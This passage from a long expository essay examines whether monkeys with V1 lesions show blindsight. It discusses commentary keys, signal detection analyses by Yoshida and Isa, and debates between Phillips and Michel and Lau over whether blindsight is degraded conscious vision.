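The argument also assumes that monkeys have visual experience in the normal field. Without that assumption, the difference between touching a light and touching the square would show only that the monkey can sort trials into two groups, which a monkey with no visual experience could in principle learn to do.

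According to LeDoux and colleagues, Stoerig and Cowey thought monkeys probably have conscious vision. Weiskrantz replied that this was "easy to accept, but not to prove", since a correct response can occur without awareness. His point applies to the normal half of the visual field as well as the affected half. The blank responses are evidence that the monkey's vision differs between the two halves. To conclude that the monkey lacks visual experience in the affected half, we have to assume that it has such experience in the normal half.

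### Why the square is not a commentary key

LeDoux and colleagues write that researchers also used commentary keys with monkeys, which makes the monkey experiment sound more like the human one than it was. G.Y. responded twice on every trial, once about the spot and once about his experience, while Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys responded only once, by touching either the light's position or the square.

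| | Patient with commentary keys | Monkey in the localisation task | Monkey in the light-or-blank task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses on each trial | Two | One | One |
| Does the subject have to say where or what the stimulus was? | Yes | Yes | No, it can touch the square |
| Can the subject indicate that it saw nothing? | Yes, with a separate key | No | Only by touching the square |
| Can one trial show both success and a denial of seeing? | Yes | No | No |

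Blindsight is defined by responding correctly to a stimulus while denying awareness of it, and a patient can do both on one trial. In the 2012 experiment, the human subject reached for each target and then reported whether he had been aware of it, so the researchers could sort his responses by both accuracy and awareness. He was faster when he was correct and aware than when he was unaware. On the trials where he reported no awareness, he was also faster when he reached to the correct place than to the wrong one, which is evidence that the target was guiding his hand on those trials.

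Researchers cannot sort a monkey's trials in this way, because no single trial shows both whether the monkey can locate a light and whether it would call that light a blank. The monkey locates lights by touching the correct corner in one task, and classifies them as blanks by touching the square in another. Researchers therefore have to combine the results of the two tasks, which means assuming that the monkey's experience of the lights was the same in both.

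That assumption is hard to check because the tasks differed in several ways. Yoshida and Isa point out that the localisation task had no outlined square and a different number of possible light positions, and that several months passed between the two tests. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, argue that the tasks may also have differed in which lights the monkeys were likely to notice. If so, a monkey could have seen the affected-field lights in the localisation task and missed them in the light-or-blank task.

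D.B. often reported being aware of the striped patches when Trevethan and colleagues tested his affected field alone, but never when they mixed in trials from his normal field. If they had measured his accuracy only in the first setting and his awareness only in the second, they would have concluded that he was unaware of the patches in both, contrary to his reports in the first. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys might have changed in the same way between the two tasks, but nobody could tell because they gave only one response per trial.

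The monkey's response also answers a different question from the patient's. Patients use a commentary key to report their experience, and the experimenter has no right answer to compare with the reply. The monkey uses the square to report whether there was a light on the screen, and the experimenter knows the answer and rewards the monkey for getting it right. Yoshida and Isa describe a yes-no answer as an introspective report in people but an economic decision in monkeys, who make it to obtain a reward.

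A patient can answer these two questions separately. G.Y. could say that something had moved and that he had not seen it. The monkey answers both with a single touch, so it cannot report a light that it did not see. If it touches the light's position, we might conclude that it saw the light, when it may only have known that the light was there. We might also take a touch on the square to mean that it experienced nothing, when it may have had a faint feeling that it did not count as a light.

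A true commentary key for monkeys would need a second response on the same trial, which is difficult to train for a reason Allen-Hermanson credits to Stoerig. Suppose a monkey has learned to pull a lever when a light flashes in the affected field. If the researchers then reward it for pressing a "no light" button after the same flash, it will tend to press the button instead of pulling the lever, because from its point of view the rules have changed.

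Yoshida and Isa's later experiment used identical targets in both tasks and ran the tasks in the same session, but their monkeys still gave one response per trial. Allen-Hermanson proposes combining the two answers in a single touch. The monkey would learn to touch a green panel for "something there" and a red panel for "nothing there", and then to touch the part of the green panel that matched the shape it had seen, an X or an O. After surgery, a monkey with blindsight might respond to an X in its affected field by touching the part of the red panel marked X. With that one touch, it would report that nothing was there and also identify the shape. But the monkey would never have been rewarded for choosing between the two parts of the red panel, so a random choice might only mean that it hadn't carried the habit over from the green one.

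## Could attention, memory or response bias explain the blank responses?

Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys may have touched the square because they had no visual experience of the light, because they were attending to something else, or because they noticed a faint signal but treated it as too weak to count as a light. In either of the last two cases, they might have consciously seen similar lights in the localisation task, and the two results together would not show blindsight.

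### Attention and memory

In the localisation task, the monkeys only had to remember to touch whatever flashed. The light-or-blank task added a second rule, to touch the square if nothing flashed. Kelly and Mole argue that the extra rule may have put more demand on working memory, which holds information while it is being used, and that this could have narrowed the monkeys' attention. People who concentrate hard on one thing often fail to notice others. In a famous experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. A monkey busy with the light-or-blank task could likewise have missed a flash it would have seen in the simpler task.

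Kelly and Mole also suspected that the monkeys attended to the normal side because the square and most of the lights were there, but they accept that later experiments dealt with this problem. Memory therefore remains the main difference between the tasks.

The human evidence on memory is hard to apply to the monkeys. According to Allen-Hermanson, people in one of the cited experiments read names while ignoring pictures of faces. The faces distracted them more when they also had to remember a difficult series of numbers, supposedly because the numbers left less memory for the reading task and so they focused on it less. The monkeys' second rule is supposed to have had the opposite effect, because it was part of the task. But remembering a rule may be more like remembering numbers, in which case it should have made the monkeys more likely to notice a flash at the edge of the screen.

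The gorilla was also irrelevant to counting passes, whereas a monkey could earn a drink by touching a light in the affected field. Kelly and Mole recognise this difference but reply that nobody knows whether a monkey with brain damage would also miss things that matter to its task.

Allen-Hermanson agrees that Cowey and Stoerig's two tasks cannot establish blindsight alone, but he doubts that attention explains the results. He compares the monkeys with patients who have dorsal simultanagnosia, a disorder of visual attention caused by parietal damage. These patients can recognise a single object, such as a face, but cannot easily shift to the next one or point to where an object is. The lesioned monkeys had nearly the reverse problem, since they located lights accurately but failed to recognise fruit or model snakes. Their lesions were also outside parietal cortex, which is important for spatial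 attention in both species. Monkeys with parietal damage do have attention problems like those of human patients.

This is a good argument against a lasting disorder of attention, but Kelly and Mole don't need to assume one. The viewers who missed the gorilla had healthy parietal lobes. A monkey with dim vision on one side might likewise miss a flash through ordinary inattention, and dim vision could also explain why it failed to recognise a snake.

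Their account also easily explains what puzzled Allen-Hermanson, which is why the monkeys stopped locating the lights. A monkey that missed a flash would have had nothing to touch. The behaviour is harder to explain if the monkeys had blindsight. Allen-Hermanson considers whether they were confused about which task they were doing, but confused monkeys should sometimes have touched the light's position, or might have touched it and then the square, as if to give both answers, and these monkeys did neither. His remaining explanation is a conjecture, untested in these monkeys, that the conscious judgement "nothing there" suppressed the unconscious response.

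### How a strict criterion can imitate blindsight

Even monkeys without a V1 lesion can locate objects that they fail to detect. *Dissociation of visual localization and visual detection in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* reports this result in monkeys that had learned both to touch the place where an object had briefly appeared and to perform a detection task. Such results are hard to interpret partly because a detection task measures an animal's willingness to report an object as well as its ability to see it.

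Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence that a stimulus is present. Because the nervous system is noisy, the amount varies from trial to trial, and even a blank trial produces some. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence on blank trials follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence on stimulus trials follows a distribution of the same shape but with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity.

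The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. A yes to a stimulus is a hit, and a yes to a blank is a false alarm. If *H* is the share of stimulus trials that end in a hit and *F* is the share of blank trials that end in a false alarm, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. An observer who becomes more willing to say yes scores more hits but also more false alarms, and *d*′ stays the same.

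In a forced-choice task with two positions, the observer can compare the evidence from each position and choose the larger amount. This requires no criterion. The difference between the two amounts averages *d*′ in favour of the correct position. Both amounts vary, and their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The observer is right whenever the difference favours the correct position, which gives

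accuracy = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where Φ reverses *z*, turning a position on the curve back into a proportion.

An observer with a *d*′ of 2 will have a forced-choice accuracy of Φ(1.41), or about 92%. In a yes-no task, the same observer's results depend on where the criterion is.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (halfway between the two averages) | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |
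| 4 | 2% | 0.003% |

With a criterion of 2, the observer says yes to only half of the stimuli. With a criterion of 4, the observer says no to almost every stimulus but still picks the right position 92% of the time when forced to choose. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys behaved very similarly, so a strict criterion could in principle have produced their results even if the monkeys saw the same thing in both tasks.

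In one study of people, bias does explain apparent blindsight. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, disrupted healthy volunteers' visual cortex with magnetic pulses to the back of the head. In the first experiment, ten volunteers looked for a faint grey bar that tilted left or right, and some trials were blank. After each pulse they said whether they had seen anything, then guessed the tilt. In this and two further experiments, the volunteers seemed to show blindsight, because they could respond correctly to things they said they had not seen. But when the researchers calculated *d*′ for both kinds of answer, they found no real difference in sensitivity.

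Lloyd and colleagues also suggest that patients with V1 damage might adopt a strict criterion because they still see normally in the rest of the visual field. By comparison, a very faint impression in the affected field may not seem worth reporting. The same could be true of monkeys with a lesion on one side.

### Static and moving targets in G.Y.

Bias alone cannot explain the gap that Azzopardi and Cowey had found between G.Y.'s sensitivity in the forced-choice task and in the yes-no task. They then compared static and moving targets in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998) and found the gap only for the static ones.

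His criterion did differ greatly between the tasks. Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), which defends the view that blindsight is weak conscious vision, reports it as about 2 in the yes-no task and about 0 in the forced-choice task. Zero on this scale is halfway between the two averages, so for an observer with a *d*′ of 2, a value of 2 corresponds to a criterion of 3 in the table. Such an observer would say yes to only 16% of stimuli.

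G.Y.'s criterion also returned to about 0, which is neutral, when the researchers asked him to say yes if he saw a target and otherwise to guess whether there had been one.

For moving targets, a strict criterion is enough to explain why G.Y. did better when forced to choose. Azzopardi and Cowey suggest that this may be why patients seem to be aware of moving targets more often than static ones. For static targets, something must also have made his yes-no answers less informative. The monkeys in Cowey and Stoerig's original experiment responded to brief stationary lights, so it was natural to ask whether they had the same gap in sensitivity.

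### Identical targets in the same session

Yoshida and Isa tested this in monkey T and monkey A, the two Japanese macaques whose recovery Yoshida had measured in 2008. They ran the main sensitivity tests 16 to 18 months after surgery in monkey T and 23 to 24 months after surgery in monkey A.

Each trial began with the monkey looking at a spot in the centre of the screen. In the forced-choice task, the spot disappeared and a small dot appeared at one of two positions, both on the same side. The monkey earned juice by looking at the dot within 700 milliseconds. The yes-no task used the same dot at the same positions, but at first it appeared on only 30% of trials. When no dot appeared, the monkey earned juice by keeping its gaze in the centre for 700 milliseconds. The monkeys performed both tasks in the same session.

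Neither task had a square on the screen, which removed another possible explanation for Cowey and Stoerig's results. When the same laboratory had shown film clips to lesioned monkeys, their first eye movement almost always went to something conspicuous on the normal side. A large white square on that side might therefore have attracted responses simply because it stood out.

Yoshida and Isa ran the tasks with a high-contrast dot (contrast 0.7) in the affected field and, as a control, with a faint dot (contrast 0.05) in the normal field. The faint dot made the monkeys' normal vision about as unreliable as their vision in the affected field. In the table, a response counts as a hit only if the monkey looked at the correct position.

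| Target | Monkey | Forced-choice correct | Yes-no hits expected | Yes-no hits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-contrast dot, affected field | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| High-contrast dot, affected field | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint dot, normal field | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint dot, normal field | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The expected figures come from the guessing calculation in the previous section, which doubles the forced-choice score and subtracts 100%. In the affected field, both monkeys scored far below the expected figure. They treated nearly half of the dots as blanks, even though they could locate more than 90% of dots when one appeared on every trial. With the faint dot in the normal field, they did about as well as expected.

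The monkeys remembered the rules. In tests with a high-contrast dot in the normal field, both animals looked at the dot on more than 98% of the trials when it appeared and kept still on more than 96% of the trials when it did not. Almost all their eye movements began within 350 milliseconds, and only 1.3% began in the second half of the period allowed, so misses were unlikely to result from indecision or running out of time.

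The faint dot also makes Kelly and Mole's explanation less likely. The yes-no task required the monkeys to remember an extra rule whichever side the dot was on. If the rule had narrowed their attention enough to hide weak stimuli, they should have missed more faint dots in the normal field too. Yoshida and Isa also tested the two sides in separate blocks of trials, so no targets on the normal side competed for attention during the affected-field tests. The lesion could still have made attention to the affected field especially fragile, but that would be a lasting attention problem caused by V1 damage, which Allen-Hermanson's comparison with parietal patients does count against.

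However, these percentages do not rule out a strict criterion. The guessing calculation assumes that a monkey either identifies the dot or has no information about it, whereas signal detection theory allows for weak evidence in between. Monkey T's scores of 93.8% and 50.6% are almost the same as those of the observer with a *d*′ of 2 and a criterion of 2, whose sensitivity is the same in both tasks. The monkeys also had good reason to be cautious about looking, because 70% of trials were blank.

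### Changing how often the target appears

To separate sensitivity from caution, Yoshida and Isa varied the share of yes-no trials that contained a dot. They changed it between blocks of more than 100 trials and discarded the first 20 trials of each block, when the monkey was still getting used to the new rate. The monkeys looked more readily when dots were common, whether or not one had appeared on that trial, and tended to keep still when dots were rare. Both animals had evidently learned how often looking was likely to be rewarded.

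Each block gave one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting hits against false alarms for all the blocks traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a monkey becomes more cautious, it moves down the same curve, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Greater sensitivity produces a different curve, which rises more steeply because the monkey gets more hits at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers could therefore compare the monkey's sensitivity in the two tasks without assuming a particular criterion.

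The curve for the affected field was lopsided. In the simplest version of signal detection theory it should be symmetrical, because the evidence varies by the same amount on blank and stimulus trials. Lopsidedness means that the amounts differ, and *d*′ then changes with the criterion, which defeats its purpose. The researchers used a related measure called *D*a instead:

*D*a = (*μ*s − *μ*n) / √[(*σ*s² + *σ*n²)/2]

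The numerator is the difference between the average evidence with a stimulus (*μ*s) and without one (*μ*n). The denominator combines the two standard deviations, *σ*s and *σ*n. If these are equal, *D*a equals *d*′. The researchers divided the forced-choice results by √2 to put them on the same scale.

In the affected field, both monkeys had significantly lower yes-no sensitivity than forced-choice sensitivity. This analysis used 6,043 trials from monkey T and 4,452 from monkey A. With faint dots in the normal field, the difference was not significant in either monkey, and monkey A's yes-no sensitivity was slightly higher. The pattern matches Azzopardi and Cowey's results for G.Y. and people with normal vision.

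The monkeys' bias was also the opposite of what a strict criterion would produce. When dots appeared on half of the trials, monkey T looked towards the affected field more readily than was best for earning juice. Monkey A had a bias of the same size, though it was not statistically significant. Both monkeys used close to the best criterion for faint dots in the normal field. So reluctance to report dots is very unlikely to explain why they missed them in the affected field.

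G.Y. had the opposite bias, towards answering "no". Yoshida and Isa attribute the difference to the task, because his bias disappeared when he had to guess, and guessing is closer to what the monkeys were doing.

The monkeys also had to move their eyes to say yes but keep them still to say no. In their 2008 work, the researchers had estimated that the monkeys needed less evidence to start an eye movement into the affected field than into the normal field. The central spot also disappeared on every trial, which makes any eye movement easier to start. A bias towards yes might therefore come from how the brain controls the eyes, without any belief that a dot had appeared.

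### Why might yes-no sensitivity be lower?

A difference in sensitivity is harder to dismiss than a difference in bias, but it depends on the theory used to calculate it. The comparison between tasks assumes that forced-choice and yes-no sensitivity differ by a factor of √2. Phillips points out that researchers have found exceptions to this rule in people with normal vision. Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that the rule did hold for G.Y., both in his normal field and for moving targets in his affected field. It also held for the monkeys when they did the same tasks with faint dots in the normal field, which is some evidence that the comparison is sound for them too.

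The monkeys' yes-no task also had three possible responses instead of two, because they could look up, look down or keep still. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013) stress that researchers using tasks with several options need to separate changes in sensitivity from a preference for particular choices. A monkey watching two positions has two chances of mistaking noise for a dot, which the simple yes-no model leaves out. But the same was true for the faint dots, so this does not readily explain why only the affected field had a gap.

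The most serious remaining alternative is a criterion that keeps changing. Azzopardi and Cowey (2001), in *Why is blindsight blind?*, proposed this for G.Y. Suppose his criterion shifted at random from one trial to the next, with a standard deviation of *s*. For his yes-no answers, this would have the same effect as adding noise to the evidence, and his measured sensitivity would fall to

*d*′ / √(1 + *s*²)

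An observer with a true *d*′ of 2 and an *s* of 1 would appear to have a yes-no sensitivity of only 1.41. Forced-choice accuracy would still be 92%, because choosing the stronger of two signals does not require a criterion. Phillips reports that G.Y.'s answers depended on earlier trials, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the same conscious signal could have guided G.Y. in both tasks.

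Yoshida and Isa's monkeys might have had the same problem. Changing the target rate shows that a monkey can adjust its criterion between blocks, but not that it holds the criterion steady within them. An unsteady criterion would lower the ROC curve, just as poorer vision would. But for this to explain the results, the monkeys' criterion would have to have been much less steady for targets in the affected field than for faint dots in the normal field, and that difference would need explaining too.

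Phillips disagrees with Michel and Lau about why patients' criterion for saying yes may be unsteady. Phillips thinks patients do experience static stimuli in the affected field, but remember too few similar experiences to know how strong one should be before they say yes. Michel and Lau think patients may have no experience to guide them. People with normal vision can say yes when they see something, but someone who sees nothing and has to guess must find another way to decide, and may keep changing it. Michel and Lau also note that G.Y. had no such trouble with moving stimuli, so a general lack of practice with the affected field cannot be the reason. If they are right, an unsteady criterion would be a result of blindsight rather than an alternative explanation.

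The monkeys' yes-no sensitivity was lower than their forced-choice sensitivity but still well above zero, so they could tell dots from blanks in the affected field better than chance. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, by contrast, almost never touched the affected-field lights when they could touch the square. Yoshida and Isa suggest that their monkeys may have guessed correctly without awareness, or may have felt that something was happening, as patients with type 2 blindsight do.

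Yoshida and Isa favour an absence of awareness, because G.Y.'s gap in sensitivity occurred only with static targets, whereas patients reported such feelings with moving ones. The two monkeys' resemblance to one man is weak support for this conclusion, especially when researchers disagree about what he experienced. Yoshida and Isa also suspect that the monkeys had little confidence in what they detected in the affected field. Testing that would require the monkeys to judge their own answers, which this experiment did not ask them to do.

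## Do patients and monkeys with blindsight lack experience, or only confidence?

The claim that lesioned monkeys lack visual experience in the affected field gets much of its support from the patient G.Y. Like the monkeys, he did better with static targets in a forced-choice task than in a yes-no task, and he can also tell researchers that he doesn't see the targets. But if G.Y. sees them faintly and is just too unsure to say so, the monkeys may also see targets faintly and be too unsure to report them.

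### The case that blindsight is conscious

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have conscious vision, but that it is so poor and unlike ordinary sight that they hesitate to call it seeing. In his view, a single conscious signal guides both their guesses and their reports, and they deny seeing because their criterion for reporting it is strict. If he is right, patients should report more awareness when researchers ask in a way that loosens the criterion, and awareness should generally rise and fall with accuracy.

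Changing the question has a large effect on what patients report. In 2001, Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white spot at many places in G.Y.'s affected field. When they told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed, except near the centre of his gaze, where some of his V1 survives. When told to press if he was aware of something, he pressed for spots across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz had earlier found the same with another patient, E.Y., who seemed densely blind when asked about seeing but had a "practically full" visual field when asked about awareness.

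Whether patients report awareness also depends on the answers they can choose from. Most experiments let them say only "seen" or "not seen". Overgaard and colleagues gave a woman known as G.R. four options, ranging from no experience through a weak one to a clear one. With two options, she had reported no awareness, but with four, she seemed to do better than chance only when she had at least a vague experience. Another patient, S.L., performed no better than chance on trials where she chose "no experience" from a similar scale. However, Michel and Lau point out that S.L. was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported some awareness on more than half of the trials. What she was aware of often didn't help her to answer.

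Phillips also tries to work out what the experience is like. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey in 2010, G.Y. could tell a red patch from a blue one 92% of the time. When he closed his eyes and opened them only after the patch had appeared, he scored 48%, no better than guessing. He had apparently been relying on how strongly each patch stood out when it appeared, rather than on its colour. He explained his success in telling red from green similarly, saying that red produced a stronger feeling.

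Phillips suggests that G.Y. experiences part of the scene as different from its surroundings, without experiencing any colour, shape or object there. Someone with such an experience could honestly deny seeing an object. G.Y. has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to a mouse under a blanket. When the stimuli were very faint, he once said his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this as a sign that some of what G.Y. calls unawareness is very dim awareness, since an absence of awareness cannot have degrees.

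G.Y. may also have personal reasons for caution. He has thought of himself as blind on his right side since he was eight, and researchers have studied him since his early twenties. He reads their papers and knows that his fame depends on performing without awareness. Such reasons cannot explain why monkeys touched the square for "no light", because monkeys know nothing about the experimenters' theories. But they might have touched it if they had an experience without shape or colour, since the lights they had learned to touch in the normal field looked quite different.

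Researchers cannot repeat Phillips's best evidence in monkeys, because they cannot ask a monkey to respond to "awareness" instead of "seeing". They can only change the rewards or how often a target appears, as Yoshida and Isa did. Such changes can make a monkey readier to respond, but researchers still cannot tell it that a vague feeling now counts.

### Equal performance without equal awareness

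Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. They deny that this awareness explains everything patients can do, and they rely mainly on evidence from static, slow or low-contrast stimuli. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues had G.Y. judge stimuli in both halves of his visual field, and weakened the stimuli in the normal half until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the normal half and 3% in the affected half.

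Boredom, tiredness or a cautious personality cannot easily explain such a difference, because G.Y. gave both sets of answers in the same experiment. Phillips replies that equal performance does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. Both will be equally accurate, although the light looks different to them. Likewise, G.Y. might use a clear but weak image on one side and a shapeless impression on the other, and the shapeless impression might have to be much stronger before he reports awareness.

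Michel and Lau answer that G.Y.'s reports also vary within the affected field. In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, he had to say which of two time intervals contained a flashed black disc. He reported awareness much more often at some locations than at others, but his accuracy did not vary in the same way. Michel and Lau ask why the same disc should look less "visual" in one location than in another. Phillips cites the same experiment in support of his own view, because at two of the locations G.Y. was 98% and 97% correct, reported awareness on more than 60% of trials and said he was "seeing a lot".

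They also argue that a vague feeling that something is there cannot help a patient say what it is. This is more convincing for slow movement than for colour. G.Y. could tell red from green by the strength of the feeling alone, but he would not be able to tell from strength alone whether a spot was moving left or right. Yet he judged slow movement accurately while reporting no awareness. To explain those trials, Phillips has to say that G.Y. experienced the direction but did not acknowledge it.

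In 2008, Persaud and Cowey tried to avoid relying on such reports. They showed G.Y. a grating in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to choose the place where it was *not*. In his normal field, he got better at this as they raised the contrast. In his affected field, he got worse. At high contrast, he chose the grating's place 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to choose it (64%). They concluded that the information was unconscious, because he would otherwise have used it to avoid the grating.

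Phillips thinks G.Y. may have chosen the place with the stronger signal unless he actually saw the grating, in which case he chose the other place. With a strict enough criterion for "seeing", he would almost never switch. This rule fits the numbers, but it is an odd one for someone trying to avoid a grating that he consciously experiences, however faintly. The idea that the information was unconscious does not fully explain the result either. G.Y. chose slowly and deliberately, and Phillips asks why unconscious information could guide such choices towards the grating but not away from it.

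The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as the point at which a person is willing to say yes. Michel and Lau suggest there is also a perceptual criterion, the level sensory activity must reach before it produces any experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire by chance, but we do not see faint elephants whenever they do. After a V1 lesion, signals that fall below the perceptual criterion might still be strong enough to guide a choice. Asking a patient about "awareness" would then lower only his criterion for answering, so he would say yes more often without experiencing more.

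Experiments on animals provide some evidence that a shift in the measured criterion can come from the sensory signals themselves. In mice, researchers used light to change the activity of neurons in V1, which shifted the criterion with little effect on sensitivity. They did this unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, so the mice are unlikely to have adjusted their strategy in time. In monkeys, changing activity in the superior colliculus made the animals more ready to report a target. Neither experiment shows that the animals' experience changed.

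Phillips considers a second criterion unnecessary, because a weak conscious signal and a strict criterion for answering can explain the results. Signal detection theory cannot show which explanation is right, since both kinds of criterion can produce the same pattern of answers. The same ambiguity applies to the results from Yoshida and Isa's monkeys, whose yes-no sensitivity was above zero. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* concludes that the dispute over blindsight will continue until researchers agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

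That disagreement affects even the practice of matching performance, which researchers use to study consciousness separately from signal strength. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* compares this to studying the effect of height while holding bone length constant, which would make no sense because taller people are people with longer bones. Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength do not vary together in blindsight. But anyone who agrees with Phillips will reject that example, so it cannot settle the matter by itself.

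### Blindsight as a failure of self-monitoring

In 2012 Ko and Lau suggested why a patient's criterion might be both strict and unsteady. The brain normally learns how strong its visual signals are when something is there, and sets the criterion accordingly. A V1 lesion suddenly weakens the signals, but the criterion may stay the same.

Suppose that before the damage an object produced an average of 6 units of evidence, on the scale where blank trials average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. With a criterion of 3, a person would detect almost every object and have very few false alarms. If the damage lowered the average to 2 and the criterion stayed at 3, the person would detect only 16% of objects. In a two-option forced-choice task, the person would still choose correctly about 92% of the time.

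Ko and Lau also simulated a simple rule for learning a new criterion. The rule found a good criterion after a gradual loss of sensitivity, but not after a sudden loss, when the criterion kept changing. As Azzopardi and Cowey had proposed for G.Y., an unsteady criterion would lower yes-no sensitivity. Phillips objects that the learning rule needs more justification and that part of the simulated result may come from how the model handled infinite or undefined criteria.

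Ko and Lau's account fits the monkeys only in part. Their V1 loss was sudden too, so their criterion might have been unsteady. But Yoshida and Isa's monkeys did not have the strict criterion that the account predicts.

Even if the model is right about patients, it does not show that they lack experience. Phillips considers it compatible with his own view, since a person could monitor conscious vision badly. Ko and Lau wrote that conscious experience is "hard to define clearly", so they set out to explain patients' criteria and confidence instead. Abid (2019) objects in *Deflating inflation* that they assumed without argument that criteria and confidence reflect what patients experience.

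Abid gives two examples in which confidence doesn't match experience. Someone with their eyes firmly shut may be sure that a cup is in front of them without seeing it, and a student who has just read Descartes may doubt everything they see while still seeing as well as before. Both examples are unusual, but experiments also provide evidence. *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes a study in which awareness of a stimulus strongly affected people's ability to discriminate it but affected their confidence much less. In another study, people could detect their own errors at above-chance rates even when the stimuli were subliminal.

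Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, asked 450 people to judge whether each stimulus followed a set of rules and to rate their confidence. Even those whose judgements were no better than chance were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The task tested knowledge of rules rather than vision, but the result shows that judging well and knowing when one has judged well are separate abilities.

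Lau has since developed a theory that would connect confidence to experience. According to Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, he holds that a sensory signal becomes conscious only when a higher-order mechanism, probably in prefrontal cortex, represents it in the right way. The same region also handles confidence in perception. Lau explicitly applies the theory to blindsight in both animals and people. If he is right, a failure of this mechanism could remove the experience itself. But that conclusion depends on his theory, so G.Y.'s low confidence cannot also be independent evidence for the theory.

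### Betting on an unseen target

Researchers have tried to measure confidence without asking people to describe their experience. In post-decision wagering, a person answers a question and then bets money on being right. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* explains that the method's inventors hoped the chance to win money would make people use knowledge they would otherwise hold back. If people answer above chance but bet no more on right answers than on wrong ones, the inventors conclude that these people are unaware of what guided their answers.

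Persaud, McLeod and Cowey gave G.Y. this test in 2007. In a yes-no detection task in his affected field, he was right on 70% of trials but bet high after only 48% of his correct answers. The researchers took this as evidence that he was unaware of the targets, because he would have done about as well by tossing a coin to place his bets.

That number is hard to interpret. Suppose, for example, that a person is right on 70 of 100 trials and can bet £1 or £2 on each, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong.

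| How the person bets | Total winnings | Correct answers followed by a high bet |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | £40 | 0% |
| High on a random half of trials | £60 | 50% |
| Always high | £80 | 100% |
| High when right, low when wrong | £110 | 100% |

Someone who knows only that they are usually right can bet high every time and get the same score in the last column as someone who knows exactly which answers are right. A person who hates losing money may bet low despite having a fair idea of the answer. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that changing the size of the bets is enough to make people look more or less aware by this measure. G.Y.'s 48% might therefore reflect caution about money.

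The matched-performance experiment of 2011 is harder to explain this way. G.Y. bet high just as often in the affected field as in the normal field, so he was no more afraid of losing there. But in the affected field his bets were less closely related to whether he was right. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew his answers there were generally good but could not tell which ones. They add that years of testing had not taught him to tell, although one might expect it to if he were having a strange but usable experience.

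Phillips objects that G.Y. would have earned most by backing every answer, so the bets may not measure his insight well. He also notes that the bets seemed to match accuracy in the affected field somewhat better than chance. If so, G.Y. had some knowledge of when he was right, even though he hardly ever reported awareness. The experiment is good evidence that his confidence was less informative about his accuracy in the affected field, but it doesn't show whether he experienced anything there.

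Monkeys can also bet on their own judgments. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys with an intact V1 judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On a random half of trials, they could instead choose a "sure bet", which always gave a small reward. They chose it most often when the motion was weak or brief. They were more accurate when they turned it down than when it wasn't offered, so they evidently chose it when they were likely to be wrong.

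Researchers do not seem to have published this test with monkeys that have V1 lesions. The test would suit these monkeys because Yoshida and Isa have already shown how to use faint dots to make a monkey's normal field about as unreliable as its affected field. If the monkey's accuracy rose after it turned down a sure bet in the normal field but not in the affected field, its results would resemble G.Y.'s in 2011. They would still be evidence about confidence, and everything Abid says about people would apply to them.

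### Lesioned monkeys that kept searching

Response times might also be some evidence of confidence. In *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events*, Cowey and Alexander timed the responses of hemianopic monkeys and one patient to targets in each half of the visual field and to blank trials. Doubt could slow a response to a target in the affected field, but so could an unconscious pull towards the target. Even if a patient's response times differed between his right and wrong answers when his reports did not, this would not show that he felt more confident on the faster trials.

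Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues used a behaviour that nobody had trained as a report. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, two monkeys with V1 lesions on one side searched a blank screen with their eyes for a hidden area. When a monkey's gaze rested there for 30 milliseconds, a bright rectangle appeared at the left or right edge of the screen. If the monkey kept its gaze in place for another 200 milliseconds, it received juice two seconds later. Once the monkey had learned the location, the researchers moved the hidden area and the monkey had to find it again.

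The monkeys learned from the rectangle in both halves of the visual field. Their search times fell significantly in all 20 analysed sessions with the rectangle in the normal field, and in 12 of 15 with it in the affected field. When the researchers left out the rectangle but still gave the juice, the monkeys did not learn. The juice apparently came too late to teach them where to look, so a signal from the affected field must have taught them.

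After a rectangle appeared in the normal field, the monkeys stopped searching and looked away from the hidden area, but after one appeared in the affected field, they kept looking in and around that area, as if they had not found it yet. Their gaze patterns before and after the rectangle appeared were significantly more alike when it was in the affected field. Kato and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were "either unaware, or subjectively uncertain" that the rectangle had appeared.

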